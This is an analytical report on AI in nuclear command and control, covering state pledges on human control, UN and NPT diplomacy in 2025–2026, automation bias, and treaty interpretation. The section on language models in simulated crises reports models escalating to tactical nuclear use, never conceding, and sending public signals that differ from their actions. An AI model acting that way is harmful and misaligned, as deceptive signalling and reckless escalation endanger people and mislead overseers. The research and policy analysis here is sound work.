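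If a treaty banned AI from recommending nuclear launches, inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the permitted program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On a later visit, they could confirm that the file was unchanged. But they could not be sure that the command centre was running that file, or that officers would not load another version in a crisis.

The fingerprint would not show what the program did, either. To learn that, inspectors would have to read the code or test it, and they might then discover how to deceive it in a war. An article in War on the Rocks describes this as a general problem for agreements on AI, because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. Missile silos are far easier to monitor because they are large, stationary and hard to mistake for anything else. Even full access to a neural network might not be enough,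 because its own developers cannot reliably predict how it will behave in a new situation.

Inspectors could check some physical safeguards, such as a switch that two officers must turn before a missile can fire, but not whether a program could bypass the switch. To verify anything else, governments would have to rely on spies, defectors and one another's word, as they do with pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. An agreement to cut the number of missiles would be much easier to verify, and it would limit the damage that faulty software could do.

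## What have states promised about human control of nuclear weapons?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will, or should, control the use of nuclear weapons. None of these statements is a treaty, and some would let AI both warn of an attack and advise on how to respond. That is a serious gap because, in experiments, people often follow a computer's advice even when better evidence contradicts it.

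### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control has roughly five stages. Satellites and radars first warn of an attack, and officers assess whether it is real and where the missiles are heading. Planners prepare response options, many of them years in advance. A leader then decides, and a communications network sends the order to the crews who fire the weapons, with codes that prove it is genuine.

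States say little about how they use AI at each stage. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reproduces researcher Alice Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources on the subject. Most of the table below draws on that comparison, so the table mainly shows what interests the three countries, not what they have deployed.

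| Stage | AI use or interest |
|---|---|
| Warning | All three countries want better or faster detection of attacks |
| Assessment | American sources want better attack assessment; Russian sources discuss predicting damage |
| Planning | American and Chinese sources discuss targeting; Russian sources discuss planning retaliation |
| Decision | No state has announced a plan to let AI decide |
| Transmission | American sources want networks that keep working under attack |

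The clearest official statement about current use of AI comes from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. According to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), its commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. The command also has non-nuclear tasks, so the statement does not show how much AI is used in nuclear warning.

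The best-known attempt to automate a launch used no AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Once switched on in a crisis, it monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions and checked whether the General Staff still answered. If it detected explosions and got no answer, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the firing order. By most accounts, even this system left this last step to the crew.

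### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control come from a definition that the US Defense Department adopted in 2012 for all weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes it. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until an operator selects and authorises the target. A human is on the loop if the weapon can attack without approval but the operator can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the weapon can attack without approval and the operator cannot stop it.

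If software drafts an order to launch nuclear missiles, an officer "in the loop" must approve the order before they fire. An officer "on the loop" has, say, two minutes to cancel it before they fire. With nobody in or on the loop, the missiles fire without anyone approving the order or having a chance to cancel it.

These definitions work well for launching a weapon but less well for the earlier stages. A president may have to approve every launch, which keeps a human in the loop for that decision, while software selects which sensor readings reach the officers who brief him. Part of the evidence for his decision is then outside human control.

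### What the pledges cover

The table gives the main pledges, most of them as the Arms Control Association quotes them. The Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

| Source | Key words | Scope | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, working paper for the 2022 Review Conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice, decision and execution | Joint political commitment |
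| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | Joint political statement |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general | National policy |
| US, national report to the 2026 Review Conference | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice and execution, "in all cases" | National policy |
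| Russia, national report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | "The field of nuclear weapons" | National policy |
| India, statement of February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions | National policy |
| Pakistan, submission to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Decisions | Support for a principle |

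The Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

The word "informing" makes the 2022 paper much broader than the statement by Biden and Xi. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president approves it. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording would also require people to control the critical steps that produced the warning and the recommendation. But the paper does not define control, so a government could claim to comply even if one officer only glanced at a screen and clicked "confirm".

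The American wording has also changed. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report drops those four words. Read strictly, the new version might allow software to handle some critical steps alone, as long as a person took part somewhere in the process. The change may only be looser drafting, since the report also adds "in all cases", and the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old policy. Kimball points out that the first draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI included a similar promise of human control of nuclear weapons, but the current version does not.

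Russia's pledge is the vaguest, since human judgment can play a "decisive role" even in a process that software mostly runs. In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. That is true, but Russia has not offered a precise alternative. Negotiators have had the same trouble defining terms for conventional weapons. After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, most states now accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). They still disagree about whether the law already requires such control.

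### Are any of the pledges binding?

A public promise can bind a state even without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court asked whether France had intended to bind itself, and the International Law Commission later added that such a promise must be clear and specific. The pledges on human control mostly describe existing policy and leave their main term undefined, so a court would probably not treat them as binding.

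In the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. It covers carrying out a decision but not the warning or advice that comes before, and Congress could repeal the provision.

The NPT's parties have not turned the national statements into a common commitment. The 2026 Review Conference adopted no final document, so it produced no agreed wording on human control.

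### The General Assembly's resolution

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

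The non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-weapon States to publish policies under which systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the objections to the resolution. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon States had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for command and control, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution left out other risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons and overlooked differences in how states manage their systems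 and what they disclose.

The Western complaint has some basis, because the resolution welcomes AI that could help verify disarmament but does not mention AI that could prevent a false alarm. Russia's argument is weaker, because accepting it would let the five nuclear-weapon States delay the discussion for everyone else by never starting their own.

The resolution's preamble quotes the promise that Britain and France made in 2022, yet both voted against the resolution. They can hardly have objected to human control itself. The resolution goes further than their promise, since it covers whole systems, including routine communications, and calls on states to explain how they put the policy into practice. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States separately objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying that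 the UN was heading towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. The companion resolution led to three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva. The talks were planned for June 2026, and in July Kimball described them as inconclusive.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

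This is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear war. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who could only cancel an automatic attack might count as involved. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne quotes, though launching one would presumably be a major military action.

The agreement is also known only from Bessent's account. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's own account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That wording is even broader and just as vague. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government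 has explained how the agreement would work.

The two countries had made more practical arrangements in September. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI system gave a false warning, a phone call to the other side might help more than any general promise. The Xinhua text does not say whether the incident channel covers military systems.

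### The prohibition treaty's appeal

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons for its members. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The 75 parties warned that using AI to command nuclear forces or detect attacks could make nuclear weapons even riskier. They urged the nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

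The conference's declaration also attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). These countries see human control as a stopgap until states abolish nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states see it as part of running an arsenal responsibly, and some may have avoided such appeals for that reason. Both groups use similar language about human control, but they disagree about whether anyone should have the weapons.

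### Do people check what the computer tells them?

People who work with a reliable computer tend to stop checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

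Missile-warning officers have far more training than those students and much stronger reasons to be careful. A newer experiment came closer to a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. That suggests training can help, though the participants were members of the public doing an online exercise with nothing at stake.

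Trained crews make such mistakes too. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. A human was in the loop, but the crew had little information from outside the system and, according to the British inquiry, only about a minute to decide.

The most famous counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. Su and colleagues cite the incident as a warning about immature technology, but it also suggests a risk with more reliable technology. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would have had less reason to doubt the alarm.

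A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could cancel out the benefits of AI:

- An old system raises a serious false alarm every 5 years, and officers reject 99 out of 100. They accept one every 500 years.
- A new AI system raises one every 50 years, but officers trust it more and reject only 90 out of 100. They still accept one every 500 years.
- If they trust it so much that they reject only half, they accept one every 100 years.

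In the last case, the machine is ten times better than the old one, but the risk of a mistaken response is five times as high, which testing the software alone would not reveal.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested what happens when AI makes the decisions itself. The most detailed study of recent models is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

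On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more severe one to imitate accidents in war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because real nuclear decisions must be made very quickly.

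The study shows that a model can be cautious in one situation and aggressive in a slightly different one, but not that AI advisers would cause a nuclear war in 95 per cent of real crises. With only 21 games, the true rate for the same models and scenarios could be as low as 76 per cent, even if every game counted as independent evidence. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game to win, in which nobody died. Companies have since released much stronger models, which might behave better or worse.

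An earlier paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found the same tendency with a different design. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five older models each run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Neither study compared the models with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and changes to the scenario strongly affected what the models chose.

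No government is known to be planning to put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that a model drafts the options for a tired officer who has ten minutes to choose. If the model left out the options for backing down, which Payne's models did not choose themselves, a human would still make the decision, but from a list that made war more likely. The pledges that cover only the decision would not prevent this.

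### Could AI give leaders more time?

AI might also make nuclear decisions safer. It can process data from many sensors at once, and the Observer Research Foundation suggests this could reduce false alarms and prevent accidental launches. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned in November 2026 that AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate, but accepted that it might identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

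Suppose missiles will land in 25 minutes. If detecting and assessing them takes ten minutes, and sending the order and launching takes eight, the leader has seven minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and assessment to six minutes, the leader has eleven. But the leader could lose those four extra minutes if the armed forces use them to prepare more options, or if the rival uses its own AI to attack faster.

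Some warning tasks suit machine learning better than others. Satellites are launched hundreds of times a year, so software that detects launches has many real examples to learn from. Software could also learn how healthy equipment behaves and flag faults. In June 1980, a faulty chip at the American air defence headquarters filled displays with missiles that no sensor had detected. A program that compared the displays with the sensor data could have spotted the mismatch immediately.

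Judging whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war is much harder, because no such attack has happened. Developers would have to train and test the software on simulations, and Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system that does well in them may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make the system ignore certain threats.

The United States has long looked for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, before treating an attack as real. AI could check the data from each kind separately. But if one model combined both into a single score, a fault in that model could make the sensors appear to agree, and officers would lose the independent check.

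AI is therefore most likely to help as a second check for faults and false alarms, with the raw data still visible to officers. Kimball would go further and keep AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority. He also wants nuclear-armed states to stop planning for prompt retaliation. If leaders could wait until they knew an attack was real, the few minutes saved by software would matter much less. Human control would still depend on the person exercising it, and in the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike.

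### Why nobody can check the pledges

Inspectors need to know what a pledge requires before they can verify it. Su and colleagues report that states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight, and that the structure of command systems is opaque and varies widely between countries. A rule about "informing" decisions might cover satellites, data centres, software and hundreds of staff.

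Even if states agreed on a definition of human control, inspectors would face the same obstacles as with any other weapons software. An inspection also could not show that officers would question the information on their screens.

An exercise might reveal more, because observers could see whether officers rejected false warnings that the organisers had planted. Skitka and her colleagues tested students in a similar way. But the state would choose the crew and the scenario, and the officers would know that no lives were at stake.

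For now, outsiders have to rely on leaks, intelligence and what governments choose to publish. The US Congress holds public hearings and passes defence budgets, so researchers can learn that American nuclear commanders use AI. They know much less about Russia and China. The US government has little reason to disclose more unless those two governments do the same.

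## What happened to AI at the 2026 Review Conference?

The 2026 Review Conference reached no agreement on AI. From 6 May, its draft final document called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the conference president removed that wording on 21 May, the day before the conference ended. The conference then failed, mainly because of a dispute over Iran that was unrelated to AI.

### What countries had proposed

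The previous conference, in 2022, ended without agreement because Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Its draft contained 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 about the future, according to Hassan Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). One passage called for more regular dialogue on the possible effects of emerging technologies, both among the nuclear-weapon States and between them and the other parties.

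In April 2025 fourteen non-nuclear-weapon States went much further in a working paper for the last Preparatory Committee session. The Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025) discusses AI alongside cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons. It warns that AI in nuclear weapons systems could lead to misinterpretations because of design flaws, biased data or misuse. Hackers could also feed false signals into a warning system and make leaders believe they were under attack.

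The paper gives as much space to the benefits. It suggests that AI could search satellite and sensor data for treaty violations, model different ways of cutting arsenals and make IAEA inspections more efficient. It does not mention how many false alarms such searches might raise.

The Initiative's main requests to the nuclear-weapon States were to:

- keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
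- promise not to attack or interfere with other states' nuclear command systems
- report regularly on what they are doing to reduce the risks from emerging technologies
- carry out independent reviews of the safety, security and reliability of their nuclear weapons and related systems
- discuss the effects of these technologies with one another and with non-nuclear-weapon States

The first request was modest, since the paper itself cites similar promises by the United States, Britain, France and China, though none by Russia. The second was more demanding, because armed forces may want to be able to disable an enemy's command system in a war. The request for reports would have been the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a government has published one.

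The Stockholm Initiative also states that managing these technologies is "not a direct implementation of article VI", though it can support disarmament. This keeps careful use of AI from counting as a substitute for cuts in arsenals. But it also makes it easier for the nuclear-weapon States to treat the paper's requests as optional, because they can ignore them without failing to carry out the article.

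Signing the paper committed a government to little. Argentina signed it, but seven months later voted against a more demanding General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear weapons.

Other proposals for the conference contained less about AI. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) came from twelve countries, four of which had also signed the Stockholm paper. Its list of eleven ways to reduce nuclear risks includes minimising vulnerabilities linked to "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", but does not mention AI.

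AI was also a minor subject in the opening debate, although the UN Secretary-General raised it on the first day. Reaching Critical Will's long editorial on the first week, in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 2* (2026), covers Iran, Ukraine, nuclear testing and nuclear sharing but does not mention AI. The same issue advertises a side event on emerging technologies and nuclear risk for 5 May, the day before the first draft appeared.

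### Five drafts in sixteen days

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated his first draft in the second week and then revised it four times. In 2022, delegates did not see a comparable text until the last week.

| Draft | Date | Length | Wording on human control and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | 107 paragraphs | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies |
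| Rev.1 | 13 May | 14 pages | Adds "in particular artificial intelligence" to the passage on those risks |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | 112 paragraphs | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; measures against risks from AI |
| Rev.3 | 21 May | 52 paragraphs | Only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev.4 | 22 May | 8 pages | As in Rev.3 |

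The zero draft gave two examples of these risks, according to the United Nations. One was interference with communications and command systems, which the Stockholm Initiative had also raised. The other was the "entanglement" of conventional and strategic forces. If a country uses the same satellites for both, for example, an enemy that attacks them in a conventional war may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

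According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), many countries welcomed the sentence on human control, but several said the draft did not deal adequately with AI in nuclear command and control. They also wanted it to require effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as well as over the weapons themselves.

That addition would have mattered because a government could read "control over nuclear weapons" as referring to guards, locks and launch codes, which prevent theft and unauthorised firing. It could have all of these and still let software decide to launch. The words "at all times" would rule out a system that leaves people in charge in peacetime but can launch by itself once a leader switches it on in a crisis.

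Viet named AI in paragraph 60 of Rev.1 after several states had pressed for stronger language, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. He did not propose a ban or inspections. The Association and the UN both describe the argument over AI as part of the disarmament debate. Their accounts mention no dispute over AI that might help a country build a bomb, or over developing countries' access to AI.

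Delegates had little chance to debate the wording of Rev.2 in public. On the morning of Monday 18 May, Viet asked them to go through the text in order, beginning with the preamble. According to an automatic transcript from the UN (2026), Russia wanted to remove the first paragraph's description of a global disarmament regime, and China agreed, while Mexico and South Africa defended the existing wording. China also suggested that everyone "make deletions from the new text" and focus on what the parties might agree on.

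Two full meetings that day did not get through the preamble's 19 paragraphs. On Tuesday the talks moved behind closed doors at the request of some parties, so Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) covers them only up to paragraph 14. The passage on AI came much later in the text, so outsiders did not hear any argument about it in the two days before Viet removed it.

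Rev.3 appeared early on Thursday. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), published the same day, reports that Rev.3 no longer contained any explicit language on human control. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) says the AI wording was removed a day later, in the final draft. Elbahtimy's date is more reliable because he wrote before the final draft existed and quoted the phrase that had replaced the old wording.

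The replacement was one item in a list of topics for reducing risk. It would only have required the nuclear-weapon States to "explore voluntary measures", with a new clause stating that no measure suits every situation. On AI, this was no stronger than the unadopted 2022 draft, which had at least called for more regular dialogue. The main addition was that the discussions would cover benefits as well as risks.

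### Who wanted the stronger wording?

Support was broad. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Cambodia argued that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

Sethi and Samudra report that Russia objected to the reference to human control, calling it unnecessary. Rauf, a former IAEA official, also names Russia as the objector. Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts, and that it insisted on wording so hedged that it meant nothing. Neither account quotes the Russian delegation on this, so it is hard to tell whether Russia objected to the whole idea or to particular words.

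Russia's own report to the conference says that human judgment plays a decisive role in its handling of nuclear weapons. By "unnecessary," Russia could mean that it already keeps people in charge and sees no need for other countries to tell it to. The objection still looks odd, because if this is already Russian policy, repeating it in a final document should be easy. Russia had also objected in 2024 to putting undefined terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

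Russia's general position on disarmament supports the same conclusion. On 5 May the head of its delegation, Belousov (2026), told the committee on disarmament that no disarmament initiative "can be considered separately from" the wider military and strategic situation. A promise to keep human control "at all times" would apply whatever that situation was, so Russia would probably resist it. However, Belousov did not mention AI, and he spoke the day before the zero draft came out.

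Other nuclear-weapon States may have been glad to let Russia object. The United States, Britain and France had complained that the General Assembly's resolution on human control ignored AI's benefits, and Rev.3 included the phrase "risks and benefits". This suggests, but does not show, that they asked for the change. The Stockholm Initiative had also wanted the parties to discuss the benefits, and Viet may just have wanted neutral wording.

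### Why the conference failed

A dispute over how to describe Iran decided the outcome. Iran objected to the zero draft naming it as a safeguards concern. The United States, which had bombed some of Iran's nuclear facilities, objected to a passage noting grave concern about attacks on them. Viet removed that passage from Rev.1 but kept one on Iran's unresolved safeguards issues, so Iran was still dissatisfied.

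By the final draft he had reduced this to a short paragraph that included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The paragraph was in brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and still wanted the document to condemn the attacks.

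On 22 May Viet decided not to put the draft forward for adoption. He told reporters that no state had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was no consensus. He said more than one section had difficulties, but called the paragraph on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure.

The American delegate blamed Iran and said that the United States had been ready to accept Rev.4. Russia regretted that Viet had not submitted the draft and, according to Rauf, called it a serious compromise. Both countries were therefore apparently willing to adopt a final document that did not mention human control. The conference failed even though the wording on human control had been removed, and restoring it would not have settled the dispute over Iran.

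The parties had other serious disagreements, over Ukraine, North Korea, nuclear testing and nuclear sharing. Flatoff and Kimball report that in the last round Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, apparently because of Russian objections. Several European states, Japan and South Korea were unhappy about these cuts. AI took up little of the conference's time compared with these disputes.

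The parties discussed the link between AI and nuclear weapons, and for 15 days the draft under discussion contained a usable sentence about it. According to the introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, an October 2026 article in Arms Control Today, the conference failed to address the link, which is a fair description of the result.

### Trimming or refusal?

One explanation for the deletion is that Viet was cutting everything he could. He reduced the text from 112 paragraphs in Rev.2 to 52 in Rev.3 by deleting some and merging others. He also removed the references to New START and the passage on the safety of Ukraine's nuclear facilities. When he presented Rev.3, he said that "divergences seem to outnumber convergences", according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026). He asked delegations to judge the text as a whole and not to suggest improvements.

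Sethi and Samudra think the nuclear-armed states refused to be bound. They point out that Mexico had used a resolution to press these states on human control only months earlier. In their view, the states rejected even softer wording to keep the issue as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations".

The need to shorten the text explains when the commitment to human control disappeared, but not what replaced it. Viet kept the subject of emerging technologies and removed only the commitment, which takes up no more than a line. He made similar changes to other passages on reducing risk. Rev.2 had urged the nuclear-weapon States to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" and to keep their weapons at the lowest feasible levels of alert. Rev.3 replaced both requests with voluntary measures.

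Most of the changes to the disarmament section also favoured states with nuclear weapons. Earlier drafts warned about "any use" of nuclear weapons, while later ones warned about "nuclear war", which could leave out a single battlefield strike. Kimball writes that the five nuclear-weapon states forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold discussions urgently. The loss of the sentence on human control fits this pattern, which random trimming would not have produced.

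Sethi and Samudra still claim more than their evidence supports. They report an objection from Russia and then attribute a shared strategy to the nuclear-armed states as a group, although four of the nine took no part in the negotiations. They also do not identify anything that a government hoped to gain by agreeing to human control later. A simpler explanation is that Russia did not want the commitment in the text, and the other four nuclear-weapon States had no strong reason to defend it.

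Supporters of the wording on human control did not defend it strongly enough either. The United States also tried to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but most of the parties insisted on it, and the final draft still called on the nuclear-weapon States to ratify it. Human control had wide support too, and all five nuclear-weapon States said they already maintained it. Yet no account of the last two days describes a country making that wording a condition of accepting the document, as the United States did with the paragraph on Iran.

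## How could the parties respond without amending the treaty?

The parties could agree on how the treaty's existing words apply to AI, but every party would have to accept the wording, and the next Review Conference is not until 2031. Smaller groups of states could act sooner by studying the technology, questioning the nuclear-weapon States or making promises of their own. These steps are much more likely to happen, though they would not settle what the treaty means.

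### Why amendment is practically closed

Any party can propose an amendment under Article VIII. The United States, Russia and Britain hold the treaty's official documents, so they must call a conference to consider the proposal if a third of the parties, or 64 of the 191, ask for one. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all parties, or 96, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every other party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal went out.

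If the Board's 35 members include the five nuclear-weapon States and India, which is outside the treaty, each of the 34 governments other than India can veto the amendment.

The amendment enters into force only when 96 parties have ratified it, again including all 34. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A 2005 amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material from theft took until 2016 to enter into force, although only two-thirds of that convention's parties had to ratify it and no country had a veto.

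An amendment to the NPT would bind only the parties that ratified it. If it banned every country from assisting a weapons programme, a supplier that did not ratify it could carry on as before. The parties have never amended the treaty, and many governments have reason to be wary of trying, because others could respond by proposing their own amendments, such as a deadline for disarmament.

### How a conference can interpret the treaty

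Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any "subsequent agreement between the parties" about its meaning or application. A review conference's final document can contain such an agreement. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for this in conclusions it completed in 2018.

The Commission concluded that the legal effect of a conference's decision depends mainly on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. A decision counts as a subsequent agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties" on what the treaty means, whatever form the decision takes. Adopting a text by consensus does not prove such agreement, because delegates may let a sentence through while reading it differently. But the agreement does not have to be legally binding for interpreters to take it into account.

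The NPT's parties have agreed on a new interpretation of the treaty before. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon States the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, though it has not entered into force. In their final document of 2000, the NPT's parties affirmed that Article V is "to be interpreted in the light of" the test-ban treaty. They gave up almost any practical use of the article without changing its text or having to ratify anything.

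Most conference texts are much weaker evidence of agreement. After the 2024 Preparatory Committee, Russia insisted on a footnote stating that the chair's summary was not a consensus document, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026). The 2010 final document has two parts, according to *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026). The president wrote a 122-paragraph review that recorded disagreements, and the parties adopted only the action plan by consensus. A sentence on AI might therefore count as a subsequent agreement if it were in the action plan, but would not if it were in the president's review.

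Other texts have every party's consent but do not interpret the treaty. In 2000, for example, the parties promised to negotiate a treaty on fissile material, but that promise did not explain any term in the NPT. Hartwell and Spilman add that states sometimes accept passages they oppose in order to get an agreed document, and feel free to disregard them later. Most parties, particularly the nuclear-weapon States, do not regard final documents as legally binding. A lawyer could still cite an agreed interpretation, but would find it harder to prove that the parties really agreed.

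Support from a large majority is not enough either. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat certain resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as subsequent agreements, because some parties to the whaling convention, including Japan, had not supported them.

Attendance raises a similar problem for the NPT. The conference's credentials committee accepted the credentials of 131 parties in May 2026, and a few more arrived later, according to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), an automatic transcript. About 60 parties were absent or had no accepted credentials. Their silence might count as consent if they knew about an interpretation and had reason to respond. The conference could make it much clearer whether silence meant consent by sending the text of the interpretation to all 191 governments and setting a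 deadline for objections.

### Testing a sample understanding

An understanding on AI and assistance could be as short as this:

> The parties understand that the assistance referred to in Articles I and II includes technical information, software, and access to an AI system or its outputs, where the State giving it knows, or the State seeking it intends, that it will help a non-nuclear-weapon State manufacture nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. This understanding does not affect the exchange of information for peaceful purposes under Article IV.

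This text would interpret the treaty rather than change it, because it only applies Article I's general words to a newer kind of help. It also does not need a definition of AI, which governments might argue about for years, because "technical information" and "software" would cover most cases.

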